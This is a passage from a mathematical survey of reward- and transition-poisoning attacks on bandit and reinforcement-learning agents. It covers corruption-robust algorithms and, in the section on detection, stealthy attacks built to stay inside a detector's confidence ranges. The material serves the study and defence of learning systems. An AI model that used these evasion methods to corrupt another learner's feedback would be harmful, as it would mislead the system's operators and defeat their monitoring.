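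\text{subject to } \; & \tilde x^\top\theta_\parallel^* \ge g + x_a^\top(\theta_\parallel^* + \theta_\perp) \quad \text{for every other arm } a,\\
& \tilde x^\top\theta_\perp = 0, \qquad \|\theta_\parallel^* + \theta_\perp\|_2 \le 1.
\end{aligned}$$

The last condition keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the genuine ones. Wang, Xu and Wang prove that the environment is attackable if and only if the best $g$ is positive. In that case, an attacker who knows $\theta^*$ can mislead any no-regret learner by changing the rewards by a total of only $o(T)$. Otherwise the environment is intrinsically robust, meaning that even LinUCB, which has no special defences, resists every attack of that size. In an ordinary bandit the arms' features are orthogonal, so lowering one arm's reward leaves the others unchanged. The target can therefore always be made to look best if the attacker may lower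 rewards without limit. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues have since studied the same question for MDPs.

An attacker who doesn't know $\theta^*$ has to find out whether the attack is possible. In the first stage of Wang, Xu and Wang's method, the attacker fakes rewards from an invented environment where the target is the best arm. The learner then picks the target often, which lets the attacker estimate its true reward. The attacker runs the test with this estimate and starts the main attack if the result is positive. With a first stage of about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, the total change to the rewards against LinUCB is of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm built to withstand corruption, it is $T^{4/5}$, well above the $o(\sqrt{T})$ that the algorithm tolerates. Both attacks worked in simulations with 30 arms and 10,000 rounds. The simulations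 used only environments that had passed the test, so they don't show how many environments are attackable. It is also not known whether a single attack could work, without knowledge of $\theta^*$, on every no-regret learner in an attackable environment.

### Attacks that avoid detection

An attacker that estimates the arms' averages during the attack tends to be detectable. In the attack on UCB, for instance, the first reward from each arm is genuine and the later ones are much lower. Wang, Wang and Wang use this inconsistency to detect attacks. After each pull, the learner computes the range $\hat\mu_i \pm \beta(N_i)$ for the arm's average. If nobody has interfered, all the ranges for one arm contain its true average with probability at least $1-\delta$. If an arm's ranges have no point in common, the learner reports an attack.

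Suppose there are two arms, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and the better arm's first reward is 0.9. The range is 0.59 to 1.21. The target arm's average reward is 0.4, so the attacker has to bring the better arm's average below that, say to 0.2 on the second pull. The new range is −0.05 to 0.45, which does not overlap with the first, so the learner detects the attack. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, this test usually detected the attack by Jun and colleagues.

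An attacker who knows about the test can try to stay within its ranges. After a first reward of 0.9, it can lower the arm's average over time to no less than about 0.59, which is still above a target of 0.4. If the first reward had been 0.65, the limit would have been 0.34 and the attack could have worked. Wang, Wang and Wang prove more generally, for UCB and $\epsilon$-greedy, that a stealthy attack can succeed with total changes to the rewards that grow like $\log T$ if the first reward the learner receives is less than $\beta(1)$ above the target's average. If it is more than $\beta(1)$ above, an attack that escapes detection will almost certainly fail.

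Only the first arm that the learner tries matters here. In the first round the attacker has nothing to compare the reward with, but afterwards it knows roughly what counts as low. It can make every other arm's first reward very low, then subtract the same amount from that arm's later rewards. Because the shift is constant, the arm's rewards stay as consistent with one another as the genuine ones were. For the same reason, the test cannot detect an attacker who knows a large enough constant before the first round and applies it from the start, though it works against attackers who have to learn during the attack. Wang, Xu and Wang acknowledge that a test of this kind might also detect the change between the two stages of their linear attack.

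The rule does not hold for every learner. Wang, Wang and Wang constructed a randomised algorithm that performs well without interference, but that a stealthy attacker can mislead with high probability in any environment and for any target arm. They did not study what a learner should do after the alarm, though they suggested that it could discard its estimates and start again.

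## Bandit algorithms that tolerate a budget of corruption

A learner can limit the damage from false rewards without ever detecting them. Lykouris and colleagues set this aim in 2018 and introduced the model that most later work uses. In that model, genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a weak adversary may replace them with other values in that range, up to a total corruption of $C$. Lykouris and colleagues wanted an algorithm that does almost as well as UCB when $C$ is zero and gets worse only gradually as $C$ grows. UCB falls short because it bases most of its decisions on a few early observations. Exp3 keeps its regret near $\sqrt{T}$ whatever rewards it receives, but it cannot take advantage of most of them being genuine.

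### How a few false rewards remove the best arm

The starting point is a standard algorithm called active arm elimination. It pulls the arms in rotation and computes each arm's average reward. After $n$ pulls, an arm's average has the width

$$\mathrm{wd}(n) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $K$ is the number of arms and $\delta$ a small probability of failure. When one arm's average exceeds another's by more than their two widths combined, the algorithm drops the lower arm for good.

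With two arms whose average rewards are 0.9 and 0.4, a million rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, the algorithm drops the worse arm after about 291 pulls of each if nobody interferes, at a regret of about 146. If an attacker reports 0 for every reward from the better arm and 1 for every reward from the other, the two widths add up to just under 1 after 73 pulls of each arm, and the algorithm drops the better arm. The attacker can then stop, having changed the rewards by about 110 in total. The learner picks the worse arm in all the remaining rounds, for a regret of about 500,000. Because the algorithm pulls the arms in a predictable rotation, a weak adversary can do this with as little corruption as a strong one.

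### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to widen the intervals. Corruption that totals $C$ can move the average of $n$ rewards by at most $C/n$, so Lykouris and colleagues add that amount to the width:

$$\mathrm{wd}(n) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{C}{n}.$$

With $C = 110$, the width after 73 pulls is 2.0 and the attack above no longer removes either arm. Genuine rewards then outweigh the false ones, and the algorithm drops the worse arm after about 1,270 pulls, with a regret of about 630. When nobody attacks, however, this protection means the learner needs about 970 pulls of each arm instead of 291. The learner also has to know $C$ or an upper limit on it. The regret bound is $O\big(\sum_{a \neq a^*} (\log(KT/\delta) + C)/\Delta(a)\big)$.

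Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of arm elimination side by side, each with its own averages, and a random draw decides which copy picks the arm in each round. The draw selects the slow copy with probability $1/C$ and the fast copy otherwise. The adversary has to prepare its changes before the draw, so with $C = 64$, each unit of corruption reaches the slow copy with probability 1/64, and on average about one of the 64 units does. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at most $\ln(1/\delta) + 3$ units reach the slow copy while it explores, which is about 6 for $\delta = 0.05$. Its confidence intervals therefore need only an extra width of order $\log T/n$, however large $C$ is.

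The slow copy takes about 64 times as many rounds to gather its evidence, and in the meantime the learner mostly follows the fast copy, which the attacker may have misled. So whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too. Suppose false rewards have made the fast copy drop ad A, the better one, and show only ad B. Once the slow copy has enough evidence, it drops B, which leaves the fast copy with no ads. The learner then shows A, the ad the slow copy has kept.

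A learner that doesn't know $C$ can prepare for every level at once. The full algorithm runs about $\log_2 T$ copies, called layers, and picks layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. A million rounds need 20 layers. An arm that any layer drops also disappears from all the faster layers. If $C$ turns out to be 64, layers 1 to 5 may reach the wrong conclusion, but layer 6 and the slower ones each see about one unit of corruption or less. Layer 6 drops a bad arm after roughly $\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls of its own, and this takes about 64 times as many rounds. The regret, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

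$$O\left(\sum_{a \neq a^*} \frac{K C\log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT/\delta)\right).$$

The factor $K$ arises because a slow layer divides its rounds among up to $K$ arms, while a fast layer with only one arm left picks that arm every time. When $C = 0$, the bound is worse than UCB's by a factor of $\log T$.

This protection depends on the adversary being weak. Once the fast layers have settled on ad B, only slower layers show ad A. A strong adversary sees which ad appears, so it can save its whole budget for the rounds with ad A.

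### The least that corruption must cost

Some loss proportional to $C$ is unavoidable. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) shows this with two arms that always give rewards of 1 and 0. In each of the first $2C$ rounds, the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads, which takes $C$ units of corruption on average. Both arms look like fair coin tosses during these rounds, so the learner can only guess, and it loses about $C$ in genuine rewards. This holds for every learner, even one that knows $C$.

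A learner's regret can be much lower than this when measured on the corrupted rewards. Exp3 keeps that regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ at any level of corruption, because its gains in the corrupted rounds offset its losses in the genuine ones.

Lykouris and colleagues also prove a lower bound for regret on the altered rewards, for learners whose regret is logarithmic without corruption. Such a learner can try the worse of two arms only about $\log T/\Delta^2$ times. Suppose the rounds are divided into about $\log T$ intervals, each twice as long as everything before it. Some interval, from round $C$ to round $3C$, must then contain only a constant number of those tries. The adversary makes the better arm look worse than the other by $\Delta$ until round $C$, then stops. The learner hardly tries that arm during the interval, so with constant probability it doesn't detect the change. Compared with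 always playing the better arm, it gains about $\Delta C$ on the altered rewards before round $C$ and loses about $2\Delta C$ in the interval, so its regret is proportional to $C$.

### Removing the multiplier on C

These lower bounds leave a large gap below the layered algorithm's guarantee, which multiplies $C$ by a factor that depends on the arms. With ten arms and gaps of 0.1, the formula allows each unit of corruption to add about 900 to the regret, even before the logarithms. Gupta and colleagues reduced this to 10, or $K$ in general. Their algorithm is called BARBAR, for "Bad Arms get Recourse", and it never drops an arm. It divides the rounds into epochs that grow roughly fourfold in length. After each epoch it estimates every arm's gap from that epoch's rewards alone. In the next epoch it pulls each arm a number of times proportional to one over the square of the estimated gap, in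 random order. A bad-looking arm gets few pulls, but always some, so false rewards in one epoch distort the next one and then lose their influence. With high probability the regret is

$$O\left(KC + \sum_{i \neq i^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\log\Big(\frac{K}{\delta}\log T\Big)\right).$$

BARBAR can actually incur the $KC$ term in its regret bound. Suppose one arm gives reward 1, the others give 0, and the adversary uses $C$ units of corruption to report 0 for the good arm throughout one long epoch. All the arms then look equal, so in the next epoch BARBAR pulls each of them about $C$ times, including the $K-1$ arms that give no reward. Gupta and colleagues removed the factor $K$ for a learner that knows $C$, the smallest gap or the best arm's average reward, but left the general case open.

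Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, removed it with an algorithm that contains no explicit defence. According to the blog post *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, it is essentially a strategy that researchers had proposed in 2009 for adversarial bandits. The algorithm works with losses, which are 1 minus the reward, and keeps an estimate $\hat L_i$ of each arm's total loss so far. It sees only the loss of the arm it picked, so it divides that loss by the probability of picking the arm, which makes the estimates correct on average. In one version, it then picks arm $i$ in round $t$ with probability

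$$w_{t,i} = \frac{t}{(\hat L_i - x)^2},$$

where $x$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An arm with gap $\Delta$ falls behind the best arm by about $\Delta t$, so its probability is about $1/(\Delta^2 t)$. For a gap of 0.5, that is 0.04% after 10,000 rounds. Over $T$ rounds the arm gets about $\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls, much as it would from UCB.

A total corruption of $C$ can shift the difference between two arms' total rewards by at most $2C$. The best arm gains $\Delta$ per round on the other, so it makes up the difference in about $2C/\Delta$ rounds. The learner loses at most $\Delta$ in each of those rounds, which suggests a total loss of roughly $2C$.

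The proof takes only a few lines. Let $R$ be the expected regret on the altered rewards, $S$ the expected regret on the genuine ones, and $L = \sum_{i\neq i^*}\log T/\Delta_i$. The algorithm's regret $R$ is at most a constant $B$ times $\sum_t\sum_{i\neq i^*}\sqrt{w_{t,i}/t}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most about $B\sqrt{SL}$. Since $S \le R + 2C$,

$$R \le B\sqrt{L\,(R + 2C)}.$$

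Without corruption, $R$ is at most $B^2L$, which grows like $\log T$. When $C$ is much larger than $L$, $R$ grows like $\sqrt{LC}$. The regret on the genuine rewards is then of order $L + C$, with no factor of $K$ on $C$. The algorithm does not need to know $C$ or $T$.

The $\sqrt{LC}$ bound is compatible with the lower bound of Lykouris and colleagues because theirs concerns what can happen in a single run, while Zimmert and Seldin bound an average over runs, in which lucky runs offset unlucky ones. Zimmert and Seldin's proof also assumes a single best arm, though their experiments lead them to suspect that this is unnecessary. In simulations without corruption and with average losses near 0.5, Tsallis-INF did slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB and Exp3. When the average losses shifted over time but the gaps between arms stayed the same, the regret of UCB and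 Thompson sampling grew almost in proportion to $T$.

### Linear and contextual bandits

In a linear bandit, how far a false reward for one arm shifts the estimates for the others depends on how well the learner already knows that arm's features. If $x_k$ is the feature list of the arm picked in round $k$, the learner's uncertainty about it is

$$u_k = \sqrt{x_k^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} x_k}, \qquad \Sigma_k = \lambda I + \sum_{i<k} w_i x_i x_i^\top,$$

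where $\lambda$ is a small constant and $w_i$ is the weight given to round $i$. Ordinary algorithms give every round a weight of 1. In a bandit whose arms share no features, $u_k$ is then about $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ pulls of the arm.

A false reward that is off by $c_k$ can add up to $|c_k|w_k u_k$ to the error of the estimates. With equal weights, early rounds have a large $u_k$, and the whole error can reach order $C$. The learner must then enlarge its exploration bonus by that much in every round, which adds $dC\sqrt{T}$ to the regret, where $d$ is the number of features. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, cap the influence of each round instead:

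$$w_k = \min\Big(1, \frac{\alpha}{u_k}\Big).$$

Since $w_ku_k$ is at most $\alpha$, corruption adds an error of at most $\alpha C$. If $\alpha$ is about $\sqrt{d}/C$, this is no larger than the error from ordinary noise. For example, with $d = 4$, $C = 30$ and noise of scale 1, the paper's formula gives $\alpha = 0.1$. If an arm shares no features with the others, its first reward gets weight 0.1, and its rewards reach full weight after about 180 pulls.

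He et al. prove a regret bound of $\widetilde O(d\sqrt T + dC)$ against a strong adversary when the learner knows $C$, where $\widetilde O$ omits logarithmic factors. For $d = 10$, $C = 100$ and a million rounds, this bound is 11,000, ignoring these factors and constants. The earlier bound of $d\sqrt T + dC\sqrt T$ exceeds a million, the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

The term $dC$ matches a lower bound by Bogunovic and colleagues, and an example shows why it is necessary. Suppose $d$ arms share no features, one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. A strong adversary reports 0 for the first $C$ pulls of the good arm. A learner has to pull each arm more than $C$ times before it can rule that arm out, so it wastes about $dC/2$ rounds on average before it finds the good one. Against a learner that picks arms at random, a weak adversary would use much more of its corruption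 budget on this attack, because it would have to prepare the false 0 in every round.

Robust learners can also do worse than ordinary ones when nobody attacks. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) reports simulations of an earlier layered algorithm that does not know $C$. The algorithm's regret was higher than that of ordinary algorithms at $C = 0$. At $C = 180$ and above, it beat them by a large margin and did only slightly worse than a version that knew $C$.

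If the weights $\theta_t$ change from round to round, it is harder to cap each round's influence. Algorithms for this adversarial version usually divide each observed reward by the probability of the action, as Tsallis-INF does, so a false reward of 1 counts as 100 when the action has a probability of 1%. A weak adversary gains nothing from this, because its change takes effect only 1% of the time, but a strong adversary can wait until the learner picks the rare action and use its budget then.

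Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues had found an algorithm with regret $\widetilde O(\sqrt{d^3T} + dC)$ for this case. The corruption term was already as small as possible, but the other term was $\sqrt d$ times larger than without corruption. In October 2026, Di and Gu removed that factor in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. Their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, assigns each action a radius, a number that never shrinks and that limits how far one observation can move the estimates. A term in the algorithm's objective cancels the remaining errors. The regret is $\widetilde O(\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC)$ for $K$ actions and $\widetilde O(d\sqrt T + dC)$ for general action sets. The general version replaces the action set with a fine grid whose size grows exponentially with $d$, so it is impractical to run. Both versions require $C$ to be known.

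The table compares the bounds on regret, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Adversary | Needs to know $C$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered arm elimination | weak | no | $(1 + KC)\sum_i 1/\Delta_i$ |
| BARBAR | weak | no | $\sum_i 1/\Delta_i + KC$ |
| Tsallis-INF (on average) | weak | no | $\sum_i 1/\Delta_i + C$ |
| Weighted regression (He and colleagues) | strong | yes | $d\sqrt T + dC$ |
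| CRW-FTRL | strong | yes | $d\sqrt T + dC$ |

### How attacks and defences can both have proofs

In an ordinary bandit, an attacker who knows the average rewards can control any no-regret learner with $o(T)$ total corruption, as explained in the previous section. Yet the algorithm of He and colleagues has low regret whenever the learner knows $C$ and $C$ is $o(T)$. The two results are compatible because the attacker and the designer choose in a different order in each.

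An attacker uses up some of its corruption budget each time the learner tries a non-target arm, so it needs a larger budget to take over a learner that explores more. Designers of robust learners use this effect. If the learner keeps testing every arm until $C$ units of false rewards could no longer explain the results, an attacker with a budget of $C$ will exhaust it before the testing ends.

Suppose a designer prepares a learner for a million rounds and a corruption budget of $C = T^{0.6}$, which is about 4,000. The learner survives an attack of that size, but an attacker with a budget of $T^{0.8}$, about 63,000 and still $o(T)$, can take it over. Preparing for $T^{0.8}$ instead would raise the regret to order $dT^{0.8}$, and an attacker with $T^{0.9}$ could then take over that learner. A learner can be designed to survive any given $o(T)$ budget, but no no-regret learner survives all of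 them. The earlier experiments on ExpRb fit this pattern.

BARBAR and Tsallis-INF have guarantees that hold for every $C$, and neither algorithm needs $C$ as an input. These guarantees are compatible with the attacks because they use the weak measure of corruption. When an attacker subtracts 0.6 from every reward of the better arm, as in the earlier example, the changes that take effect may total a few hundred, but the weak measure counts 0.6 in every round, or 600,000 over a million rounds. The attack succeeds, and a guarantee of order $C$ still holds because 600,000 is more than the learner can lose.

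### Learners that do not know C

Against a strong adversary, a learner that doesn't know $C$ can tolerate only a limited amount of corruption. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) shows this for a seller who sets a price in each round and learns only whether the customer buys. Suppose customers will pay at most 0.5. A seller who tries a higher price makes no sale and loses 0.5. If the seller's regret over a million rounds is 1,000 when nobody interferes, it can try higher prices at most 2,000 times. Now suppose customers would really pay 1, but an attacker hides every sale made above 0.5. The seller sees the same results as in the first case, so it behaves the same way. The attacker hides at most 2,000 sales, and the seller loses about 499,000.

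He et al. prove the corresponding result for linear bandits. If a learner's regret is at most $R_T$ on every problem without corruption, then corruption of order $R_T/d$ can make its regret proportional to $T$. The bound is divided by $d$ because the learner spreads its exploration over many directions and the attacker needs to falsify only one of them. The lowest possible $R_T$ is of order $d\sqrt T$, so for a learner with the best performance on clean data, corruption of order $\sqrt T$ is enough, which is about 1,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

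When the corruption level $C$ is unknown, the algorithm of He and colleagues runs with a guess $\bar C$. If $C \le \bar C$, its regret is $\widetilde O(d\sqrt T + d\bar C)$, and otherwise it has no useful guarantee. With $\bar C = \sqrt T$, it tolerates corruption up to $\sqrt T$ and its regret is still of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. He and colleagues prove that no algorithm with this regret on clean data can tolerate more corruption, again up to logarithmic factors. A higher guess lets the algorithm tolerate more corruption but raises its regret on clean data.

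The 2023 paper on contextual search shows that even a learner that knows how likely an attack is can have regret of order $\sqrt{CT}$, where $C$ here is the expected corruption. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker will hide up to 10,000 sales from a seller, so the expected number of hidden sales is at most 100. If the seller tries high prices more than 10,000 times, it loses at least 5,000 in the 99% of cases without an attacker. If it doesn't, it never discovers the higher price when there is an attacker, and loses about 495,000 in 1% of cases. Its expected loss is about 5,000 either way.

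The limit of order $\sqrt T$ does not apply when the adversary is weak. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) discusses COBE, a method by Wei et al. that runs several copies of a robust algorithm and chooses among them at random. COBE removes the need to know $C$, provided that the adversary fixes its changes before the method draws the copy for that round. He et al. point out that combining COBE with their own algorithm gives a regret of $\widetilde O(d\sqrt T + dC)$ when $C$ is unknown and defined by the weak measure.

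Even then, not knowing $C$ can add a little regret. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller like the one above and an attacker who chooses which rounds to attack before selling begins. A seller that doesn't know $C$ cannot guarantee, with probability at least $1 - 1/T$ for every $C$, that its regret stays below a constant multiple of $C$ plus a term that grows more slowly than $\log^2 T$. In a million rounds $\log^2 T$ is only about 190, so this added regret is tiny compared with the losses that a strong adversary can cause.

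## Teaching a target policy by changing rewards or transitions

An attacker only has to make one arm look best in a bandit, but has to make a whole policy look best when actions also affect which states come next. An environment with 20 states and five actions has $5^{20}$ deterministic policies, about 95 trillion. Researchers studied how to make an agent choose a given policy before anyone treated the problem as an attack.

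### Paying an agent to behave differently

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, study policy teaching, in which an "interested party" changes an agent's rewards to influence behaviour it benefits from. For example, a teacher can offer a student gold stars for studying, or a firm can offer a consumer discounts. The agent's task is an MDP, and the interested party can add an incentive $\Delta(s)$ to the reward in each state $s$ but cannot dictate actions. The agent then follows the best policy for the new rewards. Incentives cannot be negative, and their expected total must stay within a limit.

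If the interested party has already decided which policy it wants, a linear programme finds the payments. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) studies this version, which is the closest to a poisoning attack. Finding the policy that benefits the interested party most, among all those it can afford to induce, is much harder. Zhang and Parkes prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In their construction, the agent passes the items one by one and takes or leaves each. Taking an item costs the agent the item's weight, so the interested party has to pay that much to gain the item's value. To choose which items to pay for within its payment limit, the interested party must therefore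 solve the knapsack problem.

If the interested party doesn't know the agent's rewards, it guesses a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour so far and offers payments that would lead the agent to the target policy if the guess were right. If the agent does something else, the guess was wrong, and the new behaviour also rules out other reward functions. The method always finishes in a bounded number of rounds, and in experiments with up to 20 states and five actions it needed very few. It assumes that the agent responds to each offer as it stands, without holding out for a better one.

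Reward shaping also changes an agent's rewards, but it aims to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. The standard form adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the state. Over an infinite discounted run starting in $s_0$, these additions sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's total shifts by this same amount, so their ranking does not change, whereas an attacker needs reward changes that alter the ranking.

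### The smallest change to the rewards

Rakhsha and colleagues turned policy teaching into an attack in 2020. Their attacker can lower rewards as well as raise them. It has no fixed budget but seeks the smallest change that works, because small changes are harder to notice. In the simplest case, the victim plans from a complete description of the environment, and the attacker changes the reward table from $\overline R$ to $\widehat R$ beforehand. The attack succeeds if the target policy $\pi_\dagger$ earns at least $\epsilon$ more per step, on average, than every other policy.

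Suppose an environment has two states, and the next state is equally likely to be either one whatever the agent does. In both states, "work" gives a reward of 1 and "rest" gives 0.4. The best policy is to work all the time, but the attacker wants the agent to rest all the time, with a margin of 0.1.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to compare the target policy with its neighbours. Comparing it with every other policy would be impossible in a larger environment. A neighbour, written $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$, takes a different action $a$ in one state $s$ and follows the target everywhere else. With 20 states and five actions, there are 80 neighbours.

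The proof uses the fact that any non-optimal policy in an MDP can be improved by changing its action in one state. A target that beats all its neighbours is therefore optimal. Because the target is optimal, any policy that differs from it in several states can switch to the target's action in at least one of them without lowering its average reward. Repeating such switches eventually gives a neighbour of the target that earns at least as much as the original policy. That neighbour earns at least $\epsilon$ less than the target, so the original policy does too.

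The attacker's problem is therefore

$$\min_R\ \|R - \overline R\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho^{\pi_\dagger} \ge \rho^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}} + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } a \ne \pi_\dagger(s),$$

where $\rho^\pi$ is the average reward per step of policy $\pi$ under the rewards $R$. The number $p$ sets how the attacker adds up its changes to the table. For $p = 1$ the cost is their sum, and for $p = \infty$ it is the largest single change. If $\mu^\pi(s)$ is the share of steps that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, then

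$$\rho^\pi = \sum_s \mu^\pi(s)\,R(s,\pi(s)).$$

The shares depend only on the transitions, which this attacker does not change, so every constraint is linear in $R$. The problem is convex and always has a solution. Standard software solved it in about 0.8 seconds for an environment with 100 states.

Suppose the attacker leaves the rewards for the target's own actions unchanged. It must then lower the reward for each other action $a$ in state $s$ by

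$$\chi(s,a) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{D + \epsilon}{w}\right).$$

Here $D$ is how much more the neighbour that takes $a$ in $s$ earns per step than the target under the true rewards (negative if it earns less), and $w$ is the share of its steps that this neighbour spends in $s$. In the example, resting everywhere earns 0.4 per step, and a neighbour that works in one of the two states earns 0.7. The neighbour's average has to fall by 0.4, to 0.3, to leave a margin of 0.1. Because the neighbour spends half its steps in the state where it works, the reward for working there has to fall by 0.8, from 1 to 0.2.

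The attacker can halve the largest change by altering both rewards. If it lowers the reward for "work" by 0.4, to 0.6, and raises the reward for "rest" by 0.4, to 0.8, then resting everywhere earns 0.8 and each neighbouring policy earns 0.7.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the cost of the best attack lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\chi\|_\infty \ \le\ \|\widehat R - \overline R\|_p\ \le\ \|\chi\|_p.$$

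The upper bound comes from an attack that lowers only the rewards for non-target actions. In the lower bound, $\alpha$ measures how little the current state and action affect the next state. It is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs, so it is 1 if the next state never depends on the current state or action, and 0 if some two pairs can never lead to the same state. An attacker who changes no reward by more than $c$ can change the difference between two of the target policy's Q-values by at most $2c/\alpha$. A successful attack has to change one such difference by at least $\|\chi\|_\infty$, the largest value of $\chi$, which gives the lower bound.

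In the example $\alpha$ is 1 and $\|\chi\|_\infty$ is 0.8, so no attack can keep every change below 0.4. Moving both rewards by 0.4 therefore makes the largest single change as small as possible. The bounds are much further apart when actions have lasting effects. Rakhsha and colleagues simulated a four-state chain in which the agent moves left or right as intended 90% of the time and otherwise lands in a random state. There $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the upper bound on the largest change is 20 times the lower bound.

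### When the victim learns as it goes

A learner that does not know the environment discovers the rewards by acting, and the attacker has to change them each time they arrive. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker works out a poisoned environment beforehand and then gives the learner feedback from it. A learner with low regret settles on whichever policy is best there. The expected number of steps on which it departs from the target is at most

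$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] + 2\,\|V^{\pi_\dagger}\|_\infty\Big).$$

The regret is measured in the poisoned environment, and $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest share of steps that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target. The last term is a constant that depends on how much the target policy's prospects vary between states. In the example, they are the same in every state, so this term is zero. With $\mu_{\max} = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the number of departures is at most five times the regret.

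The table compares three ways to attack a learner whose regret over a million steps is 1,000. In each, working earns 0.2 less per step than resting, so the learner works in about 5,000 of the million steps.

| Attack | "Work" pays | "Rest" pays | Largest change | Total change over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower "work" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4,000 |
| Move both | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 400,000 |
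| Raise "rest" | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 796,000 |

Changing both rewards is the best attack on a planner if the attacker wants to minimise the largest change, but against this learner its attack cost is 100 times that of lowering the reward for "work". As in bandits, changing the reward for the target behaviour adds to the attack cost at almost every step. Raising the reward for "rest", which corresponds to an interested party who may only pay for good behaviour, has the highest attack cost. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore add the constraint that the attacker must not change the rewards for the target policy's own actions. The solution is then $\widehat R = \overline R - \chi$, whichever measure of attack cost the attacker uses.

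They tested this against UCRL, a standard low-regret algorithm for average rewards, on the four-state chain. The attacker used no knowledge of the algorithm. The learner adopted the target policy, and the attacker's average cost per step shrank towards zero. Without the constraint, the attack also imposed the target policy, but its total cost grew in proportion to time. Against a planner, by contrast, attacks that could alter the target's own actions often had a much lower cost.

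*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extended the results to discounted rewards, where the attack works on any learner that takes few clearly suboptimal steps, such as Q-learning. An attacker who can read a Q-learner's table as it changes can also adapt the attack to it, as in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

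### Why transitions are harder to poison

In the example, an attacker who can change only the transitions cannot succeed. Resting earns 0.4 and working earns 1 in both states, so a policy that sometimes chooses work earns more than one that always rests, however the agent moves between states. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that this happens whenever rewards are constant or nearly constant across states, because there is no bad state to send the agent to.

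Now suppose one state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and working adds 0.1 in either state. The next state is again random. Resting everywhere earns 0.5 per step, and working only in the good state earns 0.55. If the attacker makes working lead to the bad state 90% of the time, an agent that works only in the good state spends just 36% of its steps there and earns 0.39. Working only in the bad state earns 0.25. Resting everywhere is now best by more than 0.1, even though the attacker changed no rewards.

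Finding the cheapest change of this kind is difficult because the transitions determine how much time each policy spends in each state. When the attacker changes only rewards, these shares are fixed numbers. When it changes transitions, the shares become unknowns too, and they have to satisfy

$$\mu^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s',\pi(s'),s)\,\mu^\pi(s'),$$

which multiplies one unknown by another. The problem is no longer convex, and a solver can stop at a solution that is not the cheapest. The attacker also has to leave every state reachable, so Rakhsha and colleagues do not let any transition probability fall below a small fraction of its original value.

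The problem becomes convex again if the attacker leaves the target's own transitions alone. Each state's value under the target policy then stays the same, so the attacker can treat every other action separately, shifting its probabilities towards low-value states until that action is sufficiently worse than the target action. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that this works if the target action is sufficiently better than taking the other action and then landing in the worst state. To search for smaller attacks that also change the target's transitions, they generated many altered versions of those transitions, solved the convex problem for each and kept the smallest attack.

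| Attack on a planner | Time, 4 states | Time, 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, any action | 0.011 s | 0.83 s |
| Rewards, non-target actions only | 0.0003 s | 0.62 s |
| Transitions, any action (approximate) | 3.3 s | 157 s |
| Transitions, non-target actions only | 0.034 s | 1.2 s |

In the four-state chain, large enough changes to the rewards could achieve any margin, but no change to the transitions could achieve a margin above 0.85.

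An attacker who can change both has to decide which is cheaper for each action. The extended version gives a rule. Let $C_r$ be the cost of changing a reward by 1 and $C_p$ the cost of changing a transition probability by 1. Moving probability $m$ from a state of value $V$ to the state of lowest value $V_{\min}$ lowers the action's Q-value by $\gamma m(V - V_{\min})$. It costs $2C_p m$, because one probability falls and another rises. Lowering the reward by the same amount costs $C_r\gamma m(V - V_{\min})$. Changing the transition is therefore cheaper if

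$$\gamma\, C_r\,(V - V_{\min}) > 2\,C_p.$$

With equal costs and no discounting, this means a difference in value of more than 2. The attack that gives the paper's upper bound first diverts the agent from the most valuable states, then lowers the reward by whatever amount is still needed. A joint attack is always possible because it can change rewards alone if necessary. In simulations, joint attacks were more cost-effective than changing only rewards or only transitions.

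### Attacking an unknown environment

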